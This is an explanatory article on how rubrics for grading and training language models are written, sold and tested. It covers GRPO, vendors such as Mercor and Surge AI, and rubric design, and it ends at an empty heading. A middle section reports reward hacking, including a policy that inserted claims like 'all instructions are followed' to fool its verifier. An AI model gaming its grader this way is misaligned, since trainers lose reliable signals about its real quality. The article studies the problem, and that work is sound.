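# How rubrics are written, sold and used to train and grade language models

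## What is a rubric, and why do AI labs train on them?

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for judging a language model's responses to one particular prompt. AI labs use rubrics to grade finished models and to supply the reward that steers a model during training. Experts working for data companies write some rubrics, and language models write many of the others. Another language model usually checks responses against the criteria. Training with rubrics spread quickly in 2025, mainly because it lets labs use reinforcement learning for tasks such as medical advice, where many different answers can be good. That training method had worked best on mathematics and programming.

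A typical rubric comes from researchers at Meta. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, describe a test of how well models follow complicated instructions, and a way of training models to follow them better. One of their examples concerns a conversation about hiking in the Ozarks, a highland region of the central United States. An expert wrote seven criteria for the model's latest reply:

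1. It recommends between five and eight hikes in the Ozarks.
2. Each hike has its own section, with the trail's name as a header in bold, italics and underlining.
3. One to three short paragraphs about the hike follow each header.
4. The hikes run from shortest to longest by average completion time.
5. Each section ends with the time the hike takes.
6. Times appear in hours and minutes, in the pattern "Xhrs Xmins".
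7. Sections on different trails replace two from the previous reply, on the Bell Mountain Wilderness Loop and the Devil's Den Trail.

The language model that decides whether a response meets each criterion is the verifier, called the "judge" or "grader" in many papers. Grading is easiest when criteria are atomic, meaning that each tests only one thing and makes sense without the others. Criterion 2 is not quite atomic because it requires three kinds of formatting at once, and a response with headers in bold alone failed for that reason. Many rubrics also give each criterion a weight, a number for how much it counts, with negative weights for things the response should avoid. The Ozarks rubric has no weights.

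The list also has no criterion for whether the hiking times and descriptions are accurate. This is probably deliberate, because He and colleagues wanted to measure instruction following and kept their benchmark's prompts away from questions of fact. Still, a grader working strictly from the list could give full marks to a well-formatted reply with inaccurate descriptions.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement and distinguishes three levels of detail: a single overall judgment, separate scores for several dimensions of quality, and a set of minimal yes-or-no statements. The Ozarks list is the last kind, which has become the usual form for training.

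### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Because each choice is partly random, the same prompt can produce many different responses. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, answers a prompt several times, and each response receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats over thousands of prompts.

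Much of the work on rubrics uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The earlier standard algorithm needed a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops this second model and compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

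Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Another term in the calculation penalizes the policy for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

Suppose that four replies to the Ozarks request meet seven, five, five and three of the criteria, and that the reward is the share met. The average is five criteria and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are roughly +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training pushes the policy toward the first reply and away from the last. If all four replies had met five criteria, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a response shares the same advantage, so when a reply scores above its group's average, training reinforces its flaws along with its strengths.

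### Two older sources of reward

All of this presupposes a number for each response, and before rubrics labs had two main ways of getting one.

The older method relies on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. A lab first trains a model that can follow users' questions. It then collects human judgments about which responses are better and trains a separate reward model to predict them. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its responses score higher on the reward model. This method is appealing because people can recognize a good response without having to define one.

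However, the resulting score comes without reasons. Labs typically use tens of thousands of human labels, and *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) observed that "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact" of so much information. A reward model may overfit to length, formatting quirks or the annotators' biases. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason for seeking an alternative. Changing the standard is awkward too, because a lab that revises its safety rules has to adjust or re-collect the preference data, as Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*.

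The second way removes the learned score. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training in which a program checks the response. The program might compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of software. A correct response earns a fixed reward, and an incorrect one earns nothing. A policy has much less room to exploit these checks than a learned score, and Wolfe credits this reliability with making long, large-scale training runs possible. Much of the recent progress in models that reason step by step came from such runs.

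RLVR works only where a program can check for success, which excludes most of what people ask of an assistant. Surge AI (2025), the company whose experts wrote the AdvancedIF rubrics, illustrates this limit with IFEval, a 2023 benchmark built on 25 types of instruction that a script can check. One task asks for a research proposal of at least 250 words with no commas and no letter "c". Nonsense that met these constraints would pass. No simple script can check whether a reply keeps a professional tone, or whether three suggested restaurants suit a vegetarian. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this argument, but researchers without one describe the limitation in much the same way.

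### What a rubric adds

A rubric breaks the judgment of an open-ended response into questions small enough for a language model to answer with some reliability. The answers are then combined into a reward. Lambert describes the aim as "nearly-verifiable" criteria for prompts without clearly verifiable answers. Gunjal and colleagues call rubrics a "middle ground" between simple correctness checks and preference rankings. Like preference rankings, rubrics can cover tone, completeness or safety, but their standard is written down in advance. A researcher can see which criterion a low-scoring reply to the Ozarks request failed, and the lab can edit one line of the rubric if it decides that underlined headers are a bad idea.

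Cost is another reason to train on rubrics. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, while the equivalent from a leading language model costs less than a cent. A training run may also need grades for many thousands of new responses, far more than people could read in time. With a rubric, people (if they are involved at all) write the standard once, and the verifier applies it to every response.

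Gunjal and colleagues show that RLVR is formally a special case of this scheme. If a rubric's only criterion is "the final answer matches the known solution", with a weight of one, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, exactly as in RLVR. Adding criteria extends the method to responses that can be good in some respects and bad in others.

The equivalence does not extend to reliability, however. RLVR is dependable because a program does the checking, and a language model answering the same single question could still get it wrong. The two kinds of check can also be used together. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a system that writes a small program for a criterion when code can settle it exactly, such as how often a letter occurs, because language models are poor at this kind of counting. A language model scores every criterion,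 and where a program exists, the system averages the two results.

Unlike either older method, rubrics also require separate work for each prompt, because every prompt needs its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues tried using one generic rubric for all prompts, with items such as conciseness and correctness, and it did worse than rubrics made for each prompt. They attribute this to the generic items missing each prompt's specific requirements and common mistakes.

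### From constitutions to prompt-specific rubrics

Wolfe describes a slow transition to rubrics, in which researchers gave judging models more and more detailed instructions. No single paper introduced them. In training, the clearest ancestor is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. Bai and colleagues replaced human labels for harmful output with about ten written principles. A language model used a principle to pick the better of two responses, and a preference model trained on these picks supplied the reward. The standard was now in writing, but unlike a rubric written for one prompt, the same principles applied to every prompt, and the reward was still a learned score. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe a constitution as a prior distribution over criteria, fixed before anyone has seen the prompt,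 and a rubric as the result of conditioning on the prompt. They also point to Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method that used written rules directly as rewards in safety training.

Researchers first used prompt-specific lists to grade responses. *InFoBench* (2024) had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about whether a text followed its instructions, with a "no" for even minor inaccuracies. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical conversations and probably the best-known rubric benchmark. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, nearly ten each; *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) adds that the physicians came from 60 countries. In July 2025, two papers used such lists for training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* used checklists written by a language model for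 130,000 instructions to decide which of two responses a policy should learn to prefer. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics directly in GRPO training, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. The policy wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, a language model scored them using the rubric, and the algorithm updated the policy. The AdvancedIF work followed in November.

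### Why errors matter more in training than in grading

A lab can use the same rubric and verifier for grading and training, but the verifier's mistakes have different consequences in each. Grading doesn't change a finished model, so if the verifier wrongly passes some responses, the model's score is somewhat too high, and the lab can estimate the error by having people recheck a sample. In training, the verdicts affect what the model learns to write, so wrongly passing a response can reinforce its flaws.

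In the Ozarks example, suppose that one of the two replies that met five criteria has headers in bold only, but the verifier gives it false credit by marking criterion 2 as met when it is not. The rewards now correspond to seven, six, five and three criteria. The wrongly credited reply's advantage rises from 0 to about +0.5, while that of the other, equally good reply falls from 0 to about −0.2. Training therefore makes bold-only headers more likely, which gives the verifier more chances to repeat its mistake in the next batch. Subtracting the average would have removed an error that raised all four rewards by the same amount, so the damaging errors are those that favor some responses over others. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* cites earlier evidence that wrongly granted rewards often do more harm in reinforcement learning than wrongly withheld ones,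 and recommends atomic, objective criteria partly for that reason.

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises without the improvement it was supposed to track. The model doesn't have to intend this, because the algorithm reinforces any response that scores above the group's average, whatever the reason for its score.

He and colleagues encountered it early in their experiments, when their policy began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the verifier into passing them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that writing the criteria down does not remove the underlying problem, because rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives" and the policy learns to pass the rubric as the verifier applies it, which may differ from giving a good answer. They distinguish two ways the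 reward can mislead. The verifier may credit a criterion that the response does not meet, as with the bold-only headers. Or the verifier may judge every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important, just as a reply could satisfy the Ozarks list and still describe the trails wrongly.

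## Who sells rubrics to AI labs, and on what terms?

AI labs buy many of their expert-written rubrics from data companies, which hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals as contractors. Surge AI, Scale AI, Mercor, Turing, Handshake and Snorkel AI are among the best known. These companies usually deliver each rubric with its prompt, and sometimes with a simulated workplace in which a model must do the task.

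### The sellers and their customers

Several of these companies started in a different business. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, Mercor began in 2023 by matching programmers in India with American startups. It built an AI interviewer to screen applicants, which later helped it find professionals who could produce training data. Snorkel AI sold data-labeling software until 2025, when it switched to selling finished datasets, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*.

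| Company | Founded | Original business | Latest public figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | 2020 | Data labeling | More than $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024 |
| Scale AI | 2016 | Data labeling | About $870 million in revenue in 2024 |
| Mercor | 2023 | Recruiting | More than $2 billion in annualized revenue in June 2026 |
| Turing | 2018 | Placing software developers | About $300 million in annualized revenue, valued at $2.2 billion in March 2025 |
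| Handshake | 2014 | Job site for students | Began selling AI training data in 2025 |
| Snorkel AI | 2019 | Data-labeling software | $375 million in annualized revenue in September 2026 |

Annualized revenue projects a recent month's sales over a whole year, so it is well above what a fast-growing company has actually earned. The figures for Surge and Scale are also too old for a fair comparison with Mercor's.

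Investors have put large sums into this market in 2026. Snorkel raised $350 million in September at a $3.5 billion valuation. On November 10 Mercor announced a $750 million round at a $20 billion valuation, double that of October 2025. Brendan Foody (2026), its co-chief executive, wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the round included a purchase of employees' shares. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that the company has not disclosed how much of the money is new capital.

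Mercor had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, and it pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained in July, as summarized by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026). Snorkel charges for finished data rather than for hours of labor. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, says this lets it pay experts better and still keep healthy margins, according to Yam News (2026).

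The main customers are the companies that build the leading models. They accounted for about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Yam News also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that each leading lab spends about $1 billion a year on human-made training data.

A seller can lose much of its business quickly because there are so few large customers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. OpenAI and Google, which compete with Meta, then stopped working with Scale, and Scale's rivals took over that business. Labs can also do the work themselves, which saves them the seller's margin and keeps their training priorities private.

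Mercor expects model developers' share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more evaluation and training services to other businesses. It also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek clients there, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of Scale AI and of Micro1, a smaller competitor, have criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, though they have their own commercial interest in the dispute. Foody rejects the accusation that these sales help anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Kulikova reports for the Russian outlet rb.ru.

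### What a lab receives

The simplest product is a prompt with a rubric. In the best-documented example, Meta bought the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF from Surge AI. The price and the full contract don't appear to be public.

A lab may also order an ideal response to each prompt, which the model can learn to imitate directly. Or it may order human verdicts, in which people judge whether a model's responses meet the criteria. These verdicts can show how often a verifier is right and expose a badly written rubric. Deutscher reports that when two of Snorkel's reviewers score the same response differently, the company treats this as a likely sign that the criteria are inconsistent, and revises them. Some of its grading guidelines run to several pages.

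The most elaborate product is an environment, a simulated setting where a model can take actions as well as write text. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program or a travel website, and can support hundreds of tasks. Each task has an instruction and a grader, which may be a program that checks the result or a language model that applies a rubric.

Mercor calls one version of this "world-building". Teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants get email accounts and calendars and act out a project at an imaginary firm, such as a mining company deciding whether to build data centers. They produce a hundred or more documents. A second team then uses this material to write tasks that a model fails, with a rubric for each.

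Labs sometimes ask only for rubrics on prompts that their current model cannot handle. Under GRPO, however, a model learns nothing from a prompt it always fails, just as it learns nothing from one it always answers perfectly. Several people who build or buy tasks told Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, that they want the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A rubric loosens this requirement somewhat, because responses that all fail overall may still meet different numbers of criteria.

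### What the work costs

Barber and Denain also provide the best public evidence on prices. They interviewed 18 people at leading labs, newer AI companies and startups that build environments, half by call and half in writing. Several said a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often come to six or seven figures per quarter, and one researcher had seen several worth $300,000 to $500,000.

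An environment that copies a simple website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee mentioned a price of roughly $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack.

Two founders independently said that labs pay about four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task as for non-exclusive use. At that ratio, a seller with six likely buyers would earn more by selling the task to all of them, and the labs would then be training on the same material as their competitors.

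All of these prices are for tasks and environments. Barber and Denain give no separate price for a rubric, and there may be no public one. Mercor's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much labor a task price covers. Contrary Research put the average pay of Mercor's experts at $85 an hour in October 2025. With a gross margin of 33%, a client would pay about $127 for that hour. A $200 task would then cover a little over an hour and a half of work, and a $2,000 task nearly sixteen hours. That time has to cover writing the prompt and the rubric, often writing an ideal response and testing the prompt against a model, and any review by someone else.

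Sellers argue that labs should be willing to pay more, because poor tasks waste expensive computing power. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, make this case for Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks. They assume that a model writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, makes 64 attempts at each task, and costs $15 per million tokens to run:

500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task in one training run

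They assume that a lab uses each task five times, which brings the total computing cost to $2,400. They argue that spending only $100 on such a task would make little sense, since a weak task would waste that much larger sum.

The $2,400 was a projection for mid-2026. When Mechanize published it in August 2025, attempts averaged about 100,000 tokens, which gives a total of about $480. The $15 was the price xAI charged outside customers to use its model Grok 4. Mechanize treats that price as what a lab gives up by using its computers for training, but the lab's direct costs may be much lower.

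The calculation also fits long tasks much better than short requests like the one about hikes. With sixteen responses per prompt, as in Gunjal and colleagues' training, and 2,000 tokens per response, the same method gives a cost of about 48 cents per run, or $2.40 over five runs. Long chains of reasoning and the verifier's work would raise this, but probably not anywhere near $2,400. For short prompts, the better reason to pay an expert is that a bad rubric can teach the model the wrong thing.

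Even at these prices, labs spend far less on tasks than on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in one year. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

### The people who write the rubrics

Pay varies widely. In November 2025 Mercor advertised contract work at $20 to $185 an hour, while Surge AI offered startup chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour for their expertise, according to a Slashdot summary of Bloomberg's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, or roughly an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour. Earnings probably differ greatly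 between contractors, but the average suggests that many work part-time or irregularly.

Workers describe it that way. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in the industry for *You Could Be Next*, a feature that The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026 and the Chinese site ifeng published in translation in October. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. People with complaints may have been more willing to talk, so we can't tell from the interviews how common each problem is. But the interviewees described specific problems with the work, some of which could affect the rubrics.

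One writer, whom Dzieza calls Katya, joined several hundred people who were inventing requests that users might make of a chatbot. For each request, they wrote an ideal response and a detailed list of what made it ideal, which took several hours per request. Katya liked the work, but Mercor paused the project after two days and later canceled it. On a later, similar project, she earned $8 an hour less and had to find requests the model failed at, with no extra time. Almost all the Mercor workers Dzieza spoke to likewise said that demands rose while deadlines shortened and pay fell.

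A screenwriter whose account appeared in Longreads (2026) was hired and dismissed on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, sometimes while writing rubrics. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". These interruptions also hurt the buyer, because a new writer has to learn the project's rules, and people who expect to lose the work soon have little reason to raise awkward questions about a criterion.

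Deadlines affect quality more directly. A retail specialist told Dzieza that the time allowed for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The specialist began asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Another chatbot then checked the result and made it sound more human if it seemed machine-written. The data companies strictly forbid this because they claim to sell verified human expertise. Their employees described removing AI-generated material as a constant struggle.

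Buyers also worry about whether experts do the work themselves. One researcher asked Barber and Denain how anyone could be sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". A founder told them that finding experts was fairly easy but managing them and checking their work was hard. A lab that pays expert prices may therefore receive some material that a language model wrote and not know which parts. How much this matters depends on whether expert-written rubrics train better models than synthetic ones, which researchers have tested directly.

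Mercor also uses software called Insightful to record working time to the second. It can flag time as unproductive, and workers may lose pay for that time. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and catch cheating. However, a television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris switched it off while reading instructions, and again after passing the time limit, and kept working without pay. If many workers do this, the records would understate how long good rubrics take, and managers who used them to set deadlines would make the problem worse.

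### Secrecy and the Mercor breach

Contractors usually don't know which lab they are working for. Projects have code names, managers refer only to "the client", and contracts forbid workers from identifying the client, even to colleagues. On public forums, some workers invent a second code name to hide the first, so a project called Raven becomes Poe.

Labs have good reasons for secrecy, because a competitor could learn from a lab's prompts and rubrics what it wants its next model to do. But secrecy also makes rubrics harder to write. For example, a writer who doesn't know whether a medical prompt will train an assistant for doctors or for the public has to guess how much explanation a good response should include. Detailed instructions from the lab could solve this, but outsiders can't know how often labs provide them.

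In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders reach a company through software or services it gets from others. Wired reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor because of the incident, and according to Zhidongxi, Meta had not resumed it by late July. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also describes Meta as a customer lost to the breach. The damage to Mercor's sales seems to have been limited, since its annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June. When labs share a supplier, one break-in can put several competitors' projects at risk, even if the writers don't know the clients' names.

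### When the seller also ranks the models

Mercor both ranks AI models and sells data that could improve them. Its APEX benchmark, released in October 2025, tested models on 200 tasks from investment banking, consulting, law and medicine. About 100 experts helped develop it, and the rubrics averaged 29 criteria per task. GPT-5 scored highest of the 21 models, at 64.2%, but Mercor considered none of them good enough to do professional work unsupervised. In January 2026 Mercor added APEX-Agents, which tests models on longer tasks in simulated workplaces. Every model completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks.

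These detailed tests are useful measurements and expensive to make, but they also serve as advertising. A lab that sees a low score learns that its model needs better training data in law or banking, which Mercor sells. Mercor's website links to "Off-the-shelf data" in the same menu as the rankings. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* also supports the sales pitch by finding that only 208 of 923 occupations have a task covered by at least five benchmark prompts.

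The companies in the rankings are also Mercor's main source of income, so it has a reason not to embarrass its largest customers. There is no public sign that it has favored one. But even if Mercor treats every model equally, experts from the same network, following similar guidelines, may write rubrics both for the benchmark and for sale. A lab that trains on the purchased rubrics could then rise in the rankings partly because its model has learned what Mercor's writers tend to ask for. Mercor keeps its main APEX test set out of training data, which prevents direct copying but doesn't remove this advantage. A buyer could reduce the risk by checking improvements on a benchmark from an organization that sold it no data.

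Some research on rubrics involves a similar conflict of interest. Gunjal and colleagues worked at Scale AI, and Surge AI has publicly argued for the rubrics it sells. Both companies benefit if labs conclude that rubrics work and that people should write them. This doesn't make the results wrong, and other groups can repeat the experiments.

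## How is a rubric written and tested before it is used?

An expert writing a rubric usually starts with a prompt that current models answer badly, works out what the user wants, and lists what a good response should include or avoid. Other experts then review the list, and the writer may test each criterion on a language model used as a verifier. Most rubrics that labs buy stay private, but two datasets from Surge AI show the process in some detail.

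### Two datasets from Surge AI

One is AdvancedIF, the source of the Ozarks rubric. According to He and colleagues, its 1,645 dialogues fall into three categories:

| Category | Dialogues | Average criteria per dialogue | Average turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex instructions in a single message | 402 | 7.44 | 1 |
| Instructions carried over from earlier messages | 736 | 6.08 | 7.69 |
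| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 11.21 |

These averages imply about 12,400 criteria in total. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. In an example that Surge AI published, a fitness assistant has to sound encouraging, use at most two emojis per response and avoid exclamation points.

Carried-over instructions come from the user. In one dialogue, a user asks for 10 to 15 family-friendly songs, later rules out the Beatles, and then asks for songs the model hasn't already suggested. The rubric checks the last reply against all four requirements. It doesn't grade the earlier replies, so it can miss mistakes in them.

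Surge designed the other dataset, ComplexConstraints, for training as well as grading, and released it in 2026. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues describe 1,000 training prompts and a separate public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria. Each prompt has 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19. Business writing makes up 39% of the training set and scheduling 22%. The rest covers tasks such as data sorting, personal planning and creative writing. *Complex-IF and Beyond* (2026), a workshop paper by an overlapping team, calls the dataset Complex-IF.

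### Choosing a prompt

For the multi-turn part of AdvancedIF, each writer had a conversation with a language model and then gave it new instructions in a final message. The team avoided ambiguous prompts and kept a prompt only if the model's last reply broke at least one instruction.

ComplexConstraints invented tasks that resemble professional work, then tried them on a leading model. One scheduling rule forbids assigning anyone with a religious dietary restriction to prepare pork. To follow it, a model has to work out which employees the rule covers and which assignments would break it.

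Keeping only the prompts that a model fails focuses expensive expert time on what models still get wrong. But it also means AdvancedIF scores don't measure how often a model follows ordinary users' instructions, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may not represent the full range of real uses. Whether a prompt counts as hard depends on which model the writers tested, and partly on luck, since a model that usually succeeds on a prompt will sometimes fail.

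In AdvancedIF, the person who writes a prompt also writes its rubric. This should keep the criteria close to what the writer wanted. However, writers can assume a requirement that they never stated in the prompt, and a model then loses credit for failing to guess it. A reviewer who didn't write the prompt is more likely to notice the omission.

### Working out what the user wants

Before writing criteria for ComplexConstraints, the experts read several model responses and restated the user's request in their own words, including the reason for it. Surge AI explains why with a question about filenames. A user asks how to get the last three characters of each filename, and adds that the goal is to pull out the file extensions. The literal request works for some files and fails for others:

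| File | Last three characters | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| report.pdf | pdf | pdf |
| photo.jpeg | peg | jpeg |
| main.c | n.c | c |

Suppose the rubric's only criterion is "The response shows how to return the last three characters." Two of four replies do this, and the other two explain how to take everything after the final dot. The literal replies get a reward of 1 and the useful ones get 0. Under GRPO, their advantages are then +1 and −1, so training makes the useless answer more likely. A criterion such as "The method returns the whole extension, whatever its length" would reverse the signs.

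Sometimes the user's aim is less obvious. Mehta and colleagues describe a person who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarizing an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request might reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, which this person doesn't need.

Reading for intent gives the rubric writer more influence over the result. The filename question includes its purpose, but many requests don't, and an expert may then write personal preferences into the rubric. One protection is to have a second expert review the criteria.

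### Wording the criteria

Most advice on wording criteria is similar. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), a set of legal and financial tasks from Scale AI, asked experts for criteria that were correct, atomic, objective and self-contained. Together, the criteria had to cover every aspect of a perfect response without penalizing the same mistake twice.

A criterion is "self-contained" if it includes whatever the verifier needs to judge it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) recommends replacing "Mentions the capital city of Canada" with "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa". The verifier can then compare the response with the criterion without having to remember the fact. The paper gives this advice to a language model that drafts rubrics, but it applies equally to people. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric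 Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) classifies a criterion as "ungrounded" if it requires checking a fact but provides no answer key, acceptable range or other way to decide.

This matters even more when the verifier doesn't receive the prompt. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's set of scientific and business tasks, gives the verifier only the response and one criterion at a time, partly because the prompt might confuse the verifier. AdvancedIF's verifier receives the whole conversation, so a criterion can refer to a previous reply.

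If the expert's answer in an answer key is wrong, even a verifier that compares responses with the key perfectly will reward that error every time the prompt comes up.

### Splitting criteria, and what it can lose

First drafts often contain compound criteria, which test more than one thing at once. Outlier's *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, a guide from Scale AI's platform for contractors, gives the example "the response identifies the correct answer and explains the reasoning". If a response does only one of these, the grader can't clearly pass or fail it. Splitting the criterion in two fixes this and shows which part the model got wrong.

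However, splitting changes how much each part of a response counts. The second Ozarks criterion requires headers in bold, italics and underlining. Suppose a reply has headers that are only bold, but meets the other six criteria. Under the rubric as written, it scores 6 out of 7, or 86%. If the expert splits the header criterion into three, the reply scores 7 out of 9, or 78%. The reply now gets credit for the bold type, but its total falls because header formatting has grown from one-seventh of the rubric to one-third. An expert who didn't intend this would have to lower the weights of the three new criteria.

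Splitting a requirement into several criteria can also give credit to a wrong answer. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 5 milligrams per kilogram, twice a day. An expert could write separate criteria for the number, the unit, the adjustment for body weight and the frequency. A response that recommends 5 grams per kilogram, twice a day, would meet three of the four, although the dose is a thousand times too high. The number and unit only make sense together, so they belong in one criterion.

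As an alternative to literal atomicity, Mehta and colleagues propose "maximum viable atomicity", which means splitting criteria into the smallest meaningful units and no further. They argue that literal atomicity can steer training toward confidently wrong answers that resemble the right one. Their approach relies heavily on the expert to know which facts are useful separately.

Shen and colleagues give a good example of excessive splitting, though in rubrics that a language model wrote. Their method calls for more detailed criteria whenever more than two of eight sample responses meet an existing one. One prompt requested a sales email for a website-speed service, as short as possible and focused on the customer's revenue. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a warning against technical jargon.

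The final rubric had thirty criteria, including ones for an analogy, case studies, statistics and an outline of the process. One rewarded naming technologies such as caching, and two separately rewarded mentioning search rankings. The rubric no longer had a word limit, only a vaguer criterion about concise language, and a short email could hardly meet all thirty criteria.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce criteria about incidental details and count the same quality twice, and they include filters to limit both problems. On average, models using the refined rubrics still predicted people's preferences more accurately than models using simpler generated ones. But the email example shows why someone who splits a rubric should then reread all of it against the prompt.

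Every added criterion costs money to review and gives the verifier another chance to make a mistake. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), the data company Handshake's method for generating rubrics, therefore recommends using the fewest criteria that still separate good responses from bad ones, and leaving out any that every current model already meets.

### Labels and weights

Surge's experts label each ComplexConstraints criterion as explicit or implicit, and as objective or subjective. An explicit criterion tests something the prompt states, while an implicit one tests something it only implies. Most careful readers would agree on the answer to an objective criterion, while a subjective one depends more on judgment.

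Scale AI's example criterion, "The response must display information in a table", is objective, and it is explicit if the user asked for a table. Whether the fitness assistant sounds encouraging is explicit but subjective. An implicit, objective criterion could come from another AdvancedIF conversation, in which a traveler wants to be back at a hotel by 8 p.m. after spending the evening 40 minutes away. The plan must have the traveler leave by 7:20, a time the traveler never mentions.

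Even when such labels don't affect the score, a lab can use them to see what kind of requirement a model tends to miss, or whether its verifier errs mainly on subjective criteria. ProfBench labels 62.9% of its criteria as reasoning, 34.1% as finding the right information and 3.0% as style.

Weights affect the score, and PRBench has experts set them in two steps. They first choose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that level's range. Critically important criteria get 8 to 10 points, while optional improvements get 1 to 3. Akyürek and colleagues expected the two steps to make weights more consistent. Tkachenko and colleagues use only three weights: 5 for critical criteria, 3 for major ones and 1 for minor ones.

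Even a wide range of weights can't guarantee that the most important criterion decides the result, because ten minor criteria worth one point each can make up for missing a critical one worth ten. For example, a response could get the main legal question wrong and recover the lost points with useful but secondary details.

PRBench also uses negative weights. For example, a tax answer loses points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when that section is irrelevant. Shen and colleagues point out that any negative criterion can be rewritten as a positive one, which in this case would reward leaving the section out. AdvancedIF has no weights, and Mehta and colleagues counted every criterion equally when they trained on ComplexConstraints.

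### Review by other people

For ComplexConstraints, one expert drafts the prompt and a reference response, which then guides the writing of the rubric. A second expert reviews the work independently, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. AdvancedIF's rubrics went through several rounds of human review.

ProfBench's experts had to justify every criterion, and a reviewer recommended keeping or improving each one. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of high standards, which seems fair, but it also suggests that a qualified expert's first draft is often not good enough. A buyer who skips review to save money may be accepting many criteria that a reviewer would have changed.

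Software can do some of the checking. PRBench used an automated check of whether criteria followed its writing rules. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a more detailed version, in which three language models examine each criterion for five properties:

- It measures only one behavior.
- Its conditions don't contradict each other.
- The prompt, response and any supplied material contain enough information to judge it.
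- It describes success and failure concretely.
- It makes clear when it applies.

These checks can find a badly written criterion, but a lab still needs someone who knows the subject to judge whether a well-written one measures the right thing.

### Testing criteria against the verifier

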